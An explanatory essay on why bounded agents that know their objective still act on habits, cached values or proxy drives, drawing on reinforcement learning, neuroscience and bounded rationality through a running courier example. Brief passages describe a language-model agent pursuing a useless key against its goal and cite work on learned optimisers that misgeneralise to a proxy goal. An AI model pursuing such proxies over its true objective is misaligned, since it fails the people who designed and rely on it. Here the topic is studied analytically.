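# Why bounded agents that know their true objective still rely on cached proxy drives

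## What it means to know a goal and act on something else

A bounded agent is a person, animal or program that has to act with limited time, memory, computing power or data. Many such agents know what they are trying to achieve but still act on a habit, a preference or a rule of thumb that usually served the goal in the past. Several fields study why. Researchers in bounded rationality examine what an agent should do when it cannot think everything through. Neuroscientists study how habits form and when they give way to deliberation. Most of the mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards.

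An agent's *objective* is the outcome used to judge its conduct. A *proxy* is something that accompanied the objective in past experience and that the agent now pursues instead.

Suppose a courier's objective is to deliver her parcels on time. For two years the ring road has been the quickest way out of the depot, and she has come to prefer it. One morning the dispatcher tells her that the ring road is closed at the river bridge. She passes the news on to a colleague, then takes the ring road anyway. She gets stuck at the barrier, and the parcels are late. She had the right goal and correct information, but she acted on a stored preference. Most days such a preference does no harm. *Of goals and habits* (Eppinger, Walter and colleagues, 2013) gives choosing a subway line to work as an example of a decision that people can make by habit.

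### Four senses of "knowing" an objective

"The courier knows her objective" can mean four things. The objective may be *represented*, meaning that something in her head, or in a program's internal state, carries information about it. She may be able to *report* it if a customer asks. She may use it to *judge outcomes*, as when she looks at the undelivered parcels at noon and counts the morning a failure. Or it may *control action*, so at the junction she predicts where each road leads and picks the one that serves the objective. Psychologists call this goal-directed control.

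On the morning of the closure, the courier knows the objective and can judge outcomes by it, but does not use it to choose what to do. The puzzle is why an agent that represents its objective, and can even state it, acts on something else. Judging outcomes falls somewhere between representing an objective and acting on it, since an agent can assess results well afterwards and still have chosen badly beforehand.

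In a machine, experimenters can test separately whether a goal is represented and whether it controls behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through small grid mazes to a goal square, with the whole maze in view as text. They trained a classifier, or probe, to read the contents of each cell from the model's internal activations. The probe recovered a blurred map, finding 83% to 99% of the goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but also labelling neighbouring cells as the goal. The model therefore represented the goal's location, if coarsely, but the goal did not fully control its moves. In separate mazes containing a key that opened nothing, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards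 it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent moves towards the key because keys and progress in games go together in its training.

A wrong move by itself, though, is weak evidence that an agent knows its goal and is acting on something else. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 57.9% on average were optimal on the map that the probe had decoded, which suggests that many of the errors came from the agent's inaccurate picture of the maze. Similarly, if a courier never heard about the closure, her *model*, meaning her knowledge of what follows from each action, is out of date, and that explains her mistake without any reference to her goals. A probe can also decode a representation that the agent doesn't use. When the researchers altered single layers at the positions the probe had read, the agent's moves did not change.

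*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internal states. On this view, calling a system goal-directed only describes how well some formal model fits it. This is a serious objection to claims that a system really has a particular goal. It has less force when the objective is fixed in advance, as the courier's is, and we are asking only whether new information relevant to that objective changes her choice.

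### Whose objective?

Much confusion comes from conflating three objectives: what the agent wants, what its designer wants, and the *selection criterion*, which is what training or evolution actually rewarded. The selection criterion may differ from both of the others. The courier wants to deliver parcels on time, and her employer, who designed the job, wants customers to order again. The selection criterion was the bonus scheme that shaped her working habits, which paid for parcels delivered per hour, even if they were late.

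Machine learning has the same three. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person selected its shape, but the cap itself optimises nothing. In the paper's main example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its performance in those mazes would be the same either way. If it seeks red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it will go to the furniture, which meets its own objective but fails the selection criterion. The designer's problem is that the agent has a different goal, which is not the problem the courier has.

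Who holds the goal also matters in the formal theory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the case where the agent holds the preferences from the case where a designer holds them on behalf of a separate learning agent, and notes that the designer may observe things the agent cannot.

Human taste buds favour sugar and fat because those foods were scarce and critical for our ancestors. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences) points out that a person who deliberately tried to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies anyway because they have the taste but not the aim. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests they lack the aim because humans had no concept of a gene until very recently. Evolution could therefore much more easily produce minds that cared about injury, sex and power than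 minds that cared about passing on genes.

A biologist today may understand genetic fitness perfectly and still decide not to have children. She is not an example of the puzzle, because fitness is the criterion that shaped her, not something she wants. She would be one if she had sincerely resolved to eat less sugar and still ate biscuits. Her taste for sugar would be the same as before, but she would now be falling short of her own objective.

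### Planning and cached values

Reinforcement learning makes the courier's morning exact. A state *s* is a situation she can be in, and an action *a* is something she can do there. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to the next state s′. The reward R(s, a) is a number for the immediate worth of the action, measured here by her own objective. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies the Bellman equation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives in this form:

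V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states that may follow, then takes the largest total. The bracketed total for an action is that action's value, Q(s, a). The equation is useful because it replaces a sum over the whole future with a relation between one step and the next.

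Suppose the courier can be in one of three states: at the depot, on the ring road or on the high street. From the depot she can turn onto either road, which earns no reward. Continuing along the ring road gets the parcels delivered on time, for a reward of 10. Continuing along the high street makes some of them late, for a reward of 6. The round then ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A planner works backwards through its model. The ring road is worth 10 and the high street 6, so at the depot the turn onto the ring road is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the turn onto the high street is worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The planner therefore takes the ring road. In a larger problem, where the final outcomes are harder to work back from, a planner can start from any guess about the values and apply the equation to every state repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

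A learner without a model can arrive at the same numbers by driving. It keeps a stored value for each action in each state and corrects that value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received and η is a learning rate, say 0.5. The bracket is the *prediction error*, which is the reward plus what the learner now expects from the next state, minus what it expected before. (Much evidence suggests that bursts in the brain's dopamine neurons carry a signal of this kind.) Suppose every value starts at 0 and the courier takes the ring road each day. On the first day, the reward of 10 raises the value of driving on from 0 to 5. The value of the turn at the depot stays at 0, because the value of driving on was still 0 when she made the turn. The turn's value rises to 2.25 on the second day and 4.5 on the third, and eventually settles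 at 9. If she also tries the high street often enough, the value of that turn settles at 5.4.

These stored numbers are *cached values*. Researchers call acting on them model-free control and acting by planning model-based control, where the "model" is the agent's knowledge of consequences, not a language model. According to *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, the cache retains which action promises the higher payoff but not which state the action leads to. The courier's 9, for example, includes no information about the road, the bridge or the parcel.

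Now suppose the bridge closes, so driving on along the ring road earns 0 instead of 10. The courier learns this before she sets out. Starting with the last normal morning, the table shows each method's values at the depot, before she turns.

| Morning | Ring road, planned | Ring road, cached | High street, both | Planner takes | Cache takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 9 | 9 | 5.4 | ring road | ring road |
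| 1st closed morning | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | high street | ring road |
| 2nd | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | high street | ring road |
| 3rd | 0 | 6.75 | 5.4 | high street | ring road |
| 4th | 0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | high street | high street |

The planner adds the news to its model and recomputes at once. The cache changes only through driving, and even then with a delay. The first wasted trip lowers the value of the ring road, but the depot value doesn't fall until a day later. The cached choice changes only after three wasted mornings. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes model-free control as replacing computation with memory. That memory stores past values, so a change in present value can enter it only through direct experience.

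The courier learned the cached 9 from the true reward, so it was not a mistake about the goal. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) note that values learned this way eventually lead to the best course of action if the environment stays the same. A real courier can use a stored answer or deliberate afresh, and the process that decides between them at each turn is usually called *arbitration*.

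### Stored responses and stored desires

"She prefers the ring road" can mean two things. She may have a *habit*, a stored response that the junction triggers regardless of what the outcome is worth today. Or she may have a *drive*, a stored desire to be on the ring road, which she can pursue with as much planning as she likes. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* uses evolution to illustrate the difference. Evolution gave simple organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and gave later animals drives, such as hunger. Genes don't prescribe opening a fridge and taking out a slice of cheese, so a hungry person has to work out those steps.

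Suppose roadworks block the courier's usual slip road, but the rest of the ring road is open. If she acts out of habit, she turns in as always and has to stop. If she has a drive to get onto the ring road, she checks the map and finds another way on. If she moves to a new depot across town, she still has that drive, but nothing there triggers the habit.

In the equations, a habit stores the chosen action and a cached value stores Q, but a drive adds something to R. Suppose being on the ring road carries a reward of 8 in itself, whatever happens to the parcels. With the bridge closed, a faultless planner now values the turn onto the ring road at 0.9 × (0 + 8) = 7.2, against 5.4 for the high street, so it drives to the barrier despite knowing about the closure. Deliberation alone does not correct for a drive that is already part of the reward being maximized, however the agent came to desire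 what was only a means.

### The devaluation test

A habit and a plan usually produce the same behaviour, so experimenters need a way to tell them apart. The standard method is the *devaluation test*. Dolan and Dayan define an action as goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and if the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Experimenters therefore change how much an animal wants an outcome and measure whether its behaviour changes. The animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes that food worthless to it, by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with something aversive. Finally, the animal gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. The food must be withheld because a few presses followed by unwanted food could correct a cached value, as happened with the courier by the fourth morning. If the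 animal presses less than it would for food it still wants, the food's current value is controlling the action.

A related test, contingency degradation, keeps the food's value the same but makes the food equally available without pressing. The bridge closure is closer to this than to devaluation, because it changes what the route leads to. In a pure devaluation, the road would stay open but the customers would cancel their orders.

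With people, the experimenter can simply say that an outcome's value has changed. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right for two different outcomes. They must answer six test questions in a row correctly to show that they can report what each action yields. They then learn that one outcome is worth fewer credits, and tilt freely for a fixed period without feedback. The task thus measures separately what a person can report and whether that knowledge controls their actions. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes a version with electric shocks. Participants first learned to respond to signals to avoid shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told participants so, and checked whether they kept responding to the signal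 for that wrist.

Sensitivity to devaluation is good evidence of goal-directed control, but insensitivity is weaker evidence of habit. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) argue in *Hierarchical Action Control* that a subject would also be insensitive if it were confused, had forgotten what the action yields, or had trouble combining a belief about the outcome with a desire for it. Turner and Balleine (2023) observe in *Stimulus control of habits* that the field has no established positive test for habits, and propose looking for direct evidence that a particular signal controls a particular response. Drives further complicate the test because an agent can pursue a drive flexibly while neglecting its true objective. A courier who has come to love the ring road, for example, may adjust sensibly to every change in how to reach it, and so look goal-directed, even though her parcels arrive late.

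### Four views of the gap

Some researchers hold that working from the goal takes too much time or computation. Keramati and colleagues treat deliberation as worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds the reward lost while the agent thinks, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* likewise looks for the best behaviour that a program on a finite machine can produce. Others argue that an agent with a poor model or poor planning can achieve its goal better by pursuing a proxy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, therefore propose choosing an agent's internal rewards by how well they advance the designer's goals. A third explanation is that learning strengthens whatever happened to precede success, and can do so without using the agent's idea of its objective. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues, against these views, that every proxy diverges from the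 objective in some environment, so an agent that has to do well in enough unfamiliar environments must end up acting from the objective itself.

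## The view that working from the goal costs too much

An agent that spends time and attention working out how to reach a goal has less of both left for reaching it. A courier who planned her route from scratch every morning, for example, would leave the depot late. An agent can therefore want exactly the right thing and still do better by acting mostly on stored answers. On this view, the gap between knowing a goal and acting from it would appear even in an agent whose desires matched its objective perfectly.

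Economists in the 1950s usually assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, can rank every outcome and has the skill to calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon replied that there was no evidence that people perform these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that a theory of rational choice should take an animal's capacity to compute as given, like its top speed, because both restrict what it can do.

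One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who receives offers one at a time. He could calculate the best price to accept each day only if he knew the probabilities of all future offers. Without them, he sets a high price, adjusts it as he sees what people offer, and takes the first offer that meets his current price. Simon calls a threshold like this an aspiration level. It is a proxy in this report's sense because the seller wants the best price he can get but decides by checking whether an offer is above a set figure, such as $15,000.

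### How search grows

Working from the goal is hard because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. An agent with 10 actions available at each of 12 steps faces 10¹², or a trillion, sequences. A machine that checked a million sequences a second would need more than eleven days to check them all. Looking only 3 steps ahead leaves 1,000 sequences, which the same machine could check in a thousandth of a second. Extra speed helps little, because a machine ten times as fast could look only one step further in the same time.

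Simon did a rough test of this on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position and stopped when he found one, so he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations.

A player who searches only a few moves ahead has to value the position where the search stops. Simon imagined a chess game that pays the players every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A sensible player would consider both the expected payment and the "goodness" of the position after the tenth move. Computing that goodness exactly would mean searching past the tenth move, which the short search was meant to avoid. The player therefore has to estimate it, and a cached value learned from earlier games gives an estimate with little computation. The player can then search the 1,000 short sequences instead of the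 trillion long ones, though the results are only as good as the cached values allow.

### The best program for the machine

It is unclear what acting well means for an agent that can't compute the best action in time. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* addresses this by changing what is judged. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given its information, but no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing takes time. An agent can also be rational in a weaker sense, if it eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

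The paper's alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs. Take a machine M, the set L(M) of all programs that can run on it, and an environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L(M)

where V measures how well the agent does when M runs program l in E. While the program computes, the agent does nothing and the world moves on, so V already includes the cost of thinking. The best program may take a poor action on a particular occasion, as long as no other program for that machine does better overall.

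Suppose the ring road is worth 10 to the courier when it is open and 0 when the bridge is closed, and a road through the city is always worth 8. The bridge closes on one morning in 250, and thinking the route through takes time worth 0.05. A program that always takes the ring road averages 9.96. A program that thinks every morning takes the city road when the bridge is closed, but it loses 0.05 each day to thinking, so it averages 9.94. The program that never thinks does better, even though it reaches a closed bridge about once every working year.

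A third program could take the ring road unless the dispatcher reports a closure, and it would earn about 9.99, minus a tiny amount for the effort of listening. The effort of planning therefore justifies the courier's decision not to replan every day, but it doesn't justify ignoring news that she has already heard and understood. To explain why an agent would ignore such news, the view needs an account of how an agent decides when to think.

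### When thinking is worth the time

Simon doubted that an organism generally knows what further search would cost it. Keramati and colleagues, in their 2011 model of habits and deliberation, assume that it can estimate both the cost and the benefit from experience. Their rule is to deliberate about an action only if

value of perfect information > average reward rate × deliberation time

The right-hand side is an opportunity cost. If the courier's usual round takes twenty minutes and is worth 10, she earns 0.5 a minute, so she gives up 0.05 when she thinks for six seconds.

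The left-hand side is what she can expect to gain by learning an action's true value. For this the habit system has to store two numbers for each action: an average value and a measure of how uncertain that average is. Say that the ring road is cached at 10 and the city road at 8. Learning the true value of the ring road helps only if it turns out to be below 8, because otherwise she would take the ring road anyway. If it is really worth 5, she switches and gains 3. Likewise, learning the true value of the city road helps only if it exceeds 10. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is the same for both roads:

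σ [ φ(d) − d Φ(−d) ], with d = (10 − 8) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(−d) is the probability of falling more than d standard deviations below the mean.

With a standard deviation of 2 on each estimate, there is about a 16% chance that the ring road is worth less than 8. When it is, switching routes gains a little over 1 on average, so the expected gain from deliberating is about 0.17. That is more than 0.05, so she deliberates. After months of steady experience, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.5. The ring road's true value would now have to be four standard deviations below its average to change her mind. The expected gain is about 0.000004, so she drives off without deliberating. She stops deliberating once the standard deviation falls below about 1.4.

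The gap between the cached values matters as much as the uncertainty. If both roads had a cached value of 10, the expected gain would still be about 0.2 at a standard deviation of 0.5, and she would go on deliberating however long she had practised. Under an older rule, the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control, so equal cached values would not by themselves keep her deliberating.

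Keramati and colleagues ran the devaluation test on a simulated animal that pressed a lever for food. After 40 training trials, the animal was still deliberating and stopped favouring the lever as soon as the food was devalued. After 240 trials, it was acting from habit, and devaluation made no immediate difference. Real rats show the same pattern. The model also fits an experiment in which rats chose between two levers that led to different but equally attractive foods, and remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. The researchers predict that the rats would have formed a habit if one food had been clearly better, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

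There is also some direct evidence that deliberation takes time and fades with practice. Rats at a fork in a maze pause and look back and forth before choosing, and do so less after long training. People take longer to respond when they have more options, until practice removes the difference. The model reproduces this slowing only roughly, because its response time rises in proportion to the number of options, whereas people's response time rises with the logarithm of that number.

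### Why the news does not trigger thought

The value of perfect information depends only on the habit system's two cached averages and their uncertainties. The dispatcher's message changes the courier's model but none of these quantities. If she deliberated, she would see at once that the ring road is now worth 0 and the city road 8. But under the rule, she deliberates only when the stored record is doubtful, and her record of the ring road leaves little doubt. The estimated gain from deliberating is therefore still 0.000004, while the actual gain from six seconds of thought would be 8, or 160 times what those six seconds are worth.

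The rule explains why the courier drives to the barrier. She could combine her objective with the news correctly, but nothing prompts her to. As it stands, the rule does not explain why her colleague, who hears the same message, takes the city road. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover how a change that someone has only heard about affects the competition between habit and deliberation. They add that people who hear of a change do override their habits in at least some cases, and that modelling this would require some way for instructions to influence the arbitration directly.

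Under the rule, an animal that has stopped deliberating starts again only through experience. In the simulated devaluation test, food stopped arriving, which gradually lowered the average reward rate, so the animal gave up less reward by taking time to think. The cached values of the available actions also drew closer together, which made thinking more valuable. After a delay, the animal started to deliberate again.

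The authors call the rule approximately optimal, but this depends on the strong assumption that deliberation always returns the true values. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when an agent starts an entirely new task. The habit system has learned nothing about the task, so the expected gain from deliberating is high, but the planner has learned nothing either, and the agent spends time deliberating that it could have spent exploring. Verbal news causes the opposite problem, because it makes the planner much better informed than the habit system and the rule does not account for this.

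### Plans that end in cached values

So far the courier either deliberates or doesn't. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people usually do some of each. They simulate the first k steps and then add a cached value for everything after that:

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_habit(s′, a′)

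Each r is a reward the agent foresees, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the situation where the simulation stops. With k = 0 this is pure habit, and as k grows it approaches pure planning. The authors call the mixture "plan-until-habit".

Detecting it required a task with more than one step of planning. Thirty people played about 400 rounds each. A first choice between two images usually led to one of two middle states and occasionally to the other. A second choice led in the same way to one of four end states. Only one end state held a point, which stayed in place for a few rounds and then moved.

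The revealing rounds were those in which a player got the unusual result twice in a row and found the point. Because of the task's layout, repeating the first choice was then the best way back to that end state, so a player who planned to the end would repeat it. A player who planned one step and then relied on cached values would credit the middle state instead, and would switch to the other first choice, which usually led there. A purely habitual player would also repeat the first choice, because it had just led to the point, so other kinds of round were used to distinguish that player from the full planner.

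The models that best described the players' first choices combined full planning with plan-until-habit, without a purely habitual component. Tighter time limits made planning shallower. Each group had only 15 people, but the result suggests that much of what earlier experiments classed as either habit or planning may lie between the two.

Deliberating may therefore not be enough for the courier. Suppose she plans only as far as joining the ring road and relies on her cached value for the rest of the trip. The closed bridge lies beyond that point, so her plan still values the ring road at 10, as her habit did. She has the right objective and correct information, but she would need a longer plan to correct the old answer.

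*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) applies the earlier comparison between the benefit of planning and the time it takes to each additional step. Looking further ahead pushes the uncertain cached value further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 2, the cached value contributes an uncertainty of 1.62 to a two-step plan and 1.46 to a three-step plan. The agent extends the most promising branch as long as the reduction in uncertainty is likely to improve its choice by more than the time is worth. As its cached values become more accurate with practice, it plans fewer steps ahead and gradually comes to rely on habit.

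Sezener and colleagues compared this algorithm with published results from a planning game in which players chose sequences of two to eight moves, some of which carried large losses. Players tended to stop considering a sequence once they met a large loss, sometimes missing a bigger gain later in the sequence. Earlier researchers had attributed this to a reflex. The algorithm shows the same tendency without one, because a sequence that starts with a large loss is unlikely to be the best and so is rarely worth exploring.

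The simulated players match real players least well on the shortest sequences. With two moves there are only four sequences to compare, and the simulated players usually found the best one. Real players often missed it if it contained a large loss. The paper's suggested explanation is that people stop searching when more search doesn't look worthwhile. But comparing four sequences takes little effort, and a stored aversion to losses would explain the same mistakes at least as well.

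### Reusing old answers

Computer scientists call it amortisation when an agent does a demanding computation once and reuses the result many times. If the courier spent ten minutes planning her route when she started the job and has driven it on 500 mornings since, the planning has taken an average of 1.2 seconds a morning.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, point out that most algorithms for reasoning about probabilities have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. They tested whether people reuse their answers. In their first experiment, 146 participants saw a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. Participants judged how likely various officers were to defect, given what others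 had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one, and half the participants saw the easier question first.

For those participants, the researchers could partly predict the answer to the harder question by putting the person's earlier answer into the calculation (a correlation of 0.28). When the easier question came afterwards, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the easier one. The correlation is modest, but if people were reusing their answers, we would expect it to depend on the order of the questions. Reuse also carried errors forward, so someone who misjudged the easy question tended to be wrong in a corresponding way on the hard one.

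An agent can't store everything, so it has to choose what to keep. Gershman and Goodman suggest that answers to frequent questions deserve storage more than answers to rare ones, and that a complicated answer saves more work but takes up more memory. By that standard, a driver gains more from storing "the ring road is quickest" than from storing what to do when the river bridge is closed, which she would hardly ever use.

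### Policy compression

Even an agent with all the time it needs may be unable to let every detail of its situation affect what it does. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat this as a problem of limited communication. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Its complexity is the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much someone could learn about the state by watching what the agent does:

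I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / P(a) ]

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. P(s) is how often each state occurs, and P(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. If the courier takes the ring road every day, her route reveals nothing about the bridge and the complexity is zero. An agent that can handle only a limited amount of this information earns the most reward with the policy

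π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp[ β Q(s, a) ]

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action in that state and β is larger for agents with more capacity. The factor P(a) pulls the agent towards whatever it does most often. When β is small, this pull dominates.

Suppose the bridge closes on one morning in ten and the rewards are the same as before: 10 for the ring road when it is open, 0 when it is closed, and 8 for the city road. The table shows the best policy at two levels of β between ignoring the bridge and responding to it perfectly.

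| Policy | Takes ring road when open | Takes ring road when closed | Average reward | Bits of information per morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bridge | 100% | 100% | 9.00 | 0 |
| β = 0.2 | 95% | 71% | 9.14 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 98% | 0.3% | 9.77 | 0.40 |
| Responds perfectly | 100% | 0% | 9.80 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.2 the courier takes the ring road on 92% of mornings overall. On a closed morning its weight is 0.92 × e⁰ = 0.92, while the city road's is 0.076 × e^1.6, or about 0.37, so she takes the closed road 71% of the time. Her values are up to date, with the closed ring road at 0 and the city road at 8, but she still usually drives to the barrier because what she knows has too little effect on her choice. She would lose only 8% of the best possible reward by ignoring the bridge altogether. However, the limit has to be severe to produce this much error. The policy at β = 0.2 uses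 less than a tenth of the information needed to respond perfectly. Such a severe limit is more plausible if she has many other things to attend to than if she only has to consider the bridge.

Lai and Gershman tested the bias towards frequent actions with 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one condition, two of the images each had two keys that were always rewarded, and one of those keys was also the correct key for the third image. An ordinary reinforcement learner would use the two rewarded keys equally often, but participants preferred the one that worked for all three images. In another condition, one image appeared three times as often as the others, and when people made mistakes on the rarer images, they tended to press the common image's key. Both effects were fairly small. In this second condition, participants whose choices depended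 little on the image got more reward if they had a stronger bias, as expected if the bias makes good use of limited capacity, while participants whose choices depended more on the image did not benefit from it.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that people take mental effort into account when they form a strategy. Their behaviour is best fit by a model in which effort grows with the square of a policy's complexity, so doubling the complexity takes about four times the effort. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, consider choices with too many options to list. People tend to think of a few generally good actions first, then ask which suits the situation. They can therefore overlook a useful action before they compare any. The courier, for example, may never think of a detour by the old toll bridge if it is useful only on closure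 days.

### Does deciding whether to think also cost thought?

One objection to this is that deciding whether to think itself takes thought, so the agent should first decide whether that is worth the time, and so on without end. In 1971 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* observes that finding the best sequence of computations for a single decision is often harder than making the decision.

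One reply is to make the check take much less computation than the thinking it controls. In the 2011 rule, the check is a short formula applied to numbers the habit system already stores, and the heavier computation of updating those numbers happens after the agent has acted. Sezener and colleagues make this a general principle for any system that controls its own reasoning. Their algorithm also stores the results of earlier checks, and the number of checks it has to redo at each step levels off as the search grows.

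The other reply, from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, is to choose the agent's whole program in advance. The agent then runs that program, which includes a policy about when to think, and doesn't have to justify its thinking at each decision. A designer or a long period of learning has already done the work of finding the program.

Both replies stop the regress, but each has a drawback. The check takes little computation because it uses only the habit's own statistics, so it also misses the dispatcher's message. Choosing a program in advance requires someone to find a good one, and the paper proves that this is possible only for simple kinds of machine, which it illustrates with an automated mail-sorting facility. A program chosen this way is also the best one for the environment its designer had in mind, so if bridges start to close every week, the courier's old policy about when to think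 will be wrong, and she can't discover this by following it.

### When proxies should give way

If agents rely on stored answers to save effort, they should stop when thinking is worth the effort. Greater uncertainty should make thinking more worthwhile, so a courier who is new to the job, or whose usual road has become unreliable, should think more than a veteran on a steady route.

Higher stakes should also make an agent more willing to think, but only if they are higher relative to everything else it could be doing. When the standard deviation is 1, the courier's expected gain from thinking is 0.0085, less than the 0.05 that six seconds of her time is worth, so she doesn't bother. If one kind of delivery has always mattered ten times as much, with its values and uncertainties ten times as large, the gain for that delivery is 0.085 and she should stop to think. If her entire job became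 ten times as valuable, six seconds would be worth 0.5, and she should keep driving by habit.

More time to decide should also make an agent more likely to work from its goal, since an agent that would otherwise be idle loses little by thinking. Suppose a courier has half an hour to consider her route while someone loads her van. She knows that the bridge is closed, and the delivery matters a great deal to her. If she still takes the ring road after thinking it over, the time and effort of thinking can't be the reason.

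## The view that a proxy can serve the goal better than the goal itself

More time to think does little to help an agent with poor information. Suppose the courier can plan for as long as she likes. She compares a main road, which she knows takes 27 minutes, with five back-street routes that she has hardly ever driven. Each back-street route really takes 30 minutes, but her estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is about 24 minutes. If she makes fresh estimates every morning, at least one back-street route looks faster than the main road about 80% of the time, and she loses three minutes by taking it. A colleague who simply likes familiar roads takes the main road and avoids that loss.

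The more routes an agent compares, the more likely it is that one of them looks good only because the agent has misjudged it. With fifty such routes, the one that looks best would appear to take 19 minutes but would actually take 30. An agent with a poor model may therefore do better on its objective by pursuing something else, such as staying on familiar roads, even when thinking takes it no time or effort.

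### The optimal reward problem

Sorg and colleagues' proposal, mentioned earlier, separates the reward that judges an agent from the reward that guides it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the choice of a guiding reward as

R* = argmax E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ], over all R in a set of candidates

Here M is the environment and G(R) is an agent whose design is fixed except for its guiding reward R. The agent acts in M and produces a history h of observations and actions, and U(h) is the total or average true reward over that history. The formula ranks guiding rewards only by how much true reward the agent earns, so the best one, R*, need not resemble the true reward.

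If the true reward is among the candidates, the best candidate does at least as well as the true reward. It is less obvious that another candidate could do better because, as Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising the true reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. He and his colleagues nevertheless conjectured that a different reward would help many limited agents but not an unlimited one.

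The objective in this problem belongs to the designer, and the agent may know nothing about it. The experiments below therefore show which goals would best serve an objective, but they don't by themselves explain how an agent could know the objective and still follow a different goal.

### Three foraging experiments

In the first experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One worm is at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, every move looks equally good and the bird moves at random.

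The researchers looked for a better guiding reward by combining the reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same position. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. An action repeated after 2 steps earns 0.5, and one repeated after 20 steps earns 0.95. A bird with this bonus searches the corridors systematically. At some planning depths, it did at least as well as a bird that had only the true reward but planned two steps further ahead. The bonus did not help once the planning depth reached 8, the furthest ahead the bird ever needs to look to find a meal.

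A short planning depth is a limit on computation, so this result also fits the previous view. In the second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square. In the third, it could see the worm but had trouble telling where it was. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

| Agent | Hidden food | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
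| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 0.0044 |
| Plans with the true reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 |
| Plans with the best proxy found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 |
| Less limited agent, for comparison | 0.1153 | 0.0903 |

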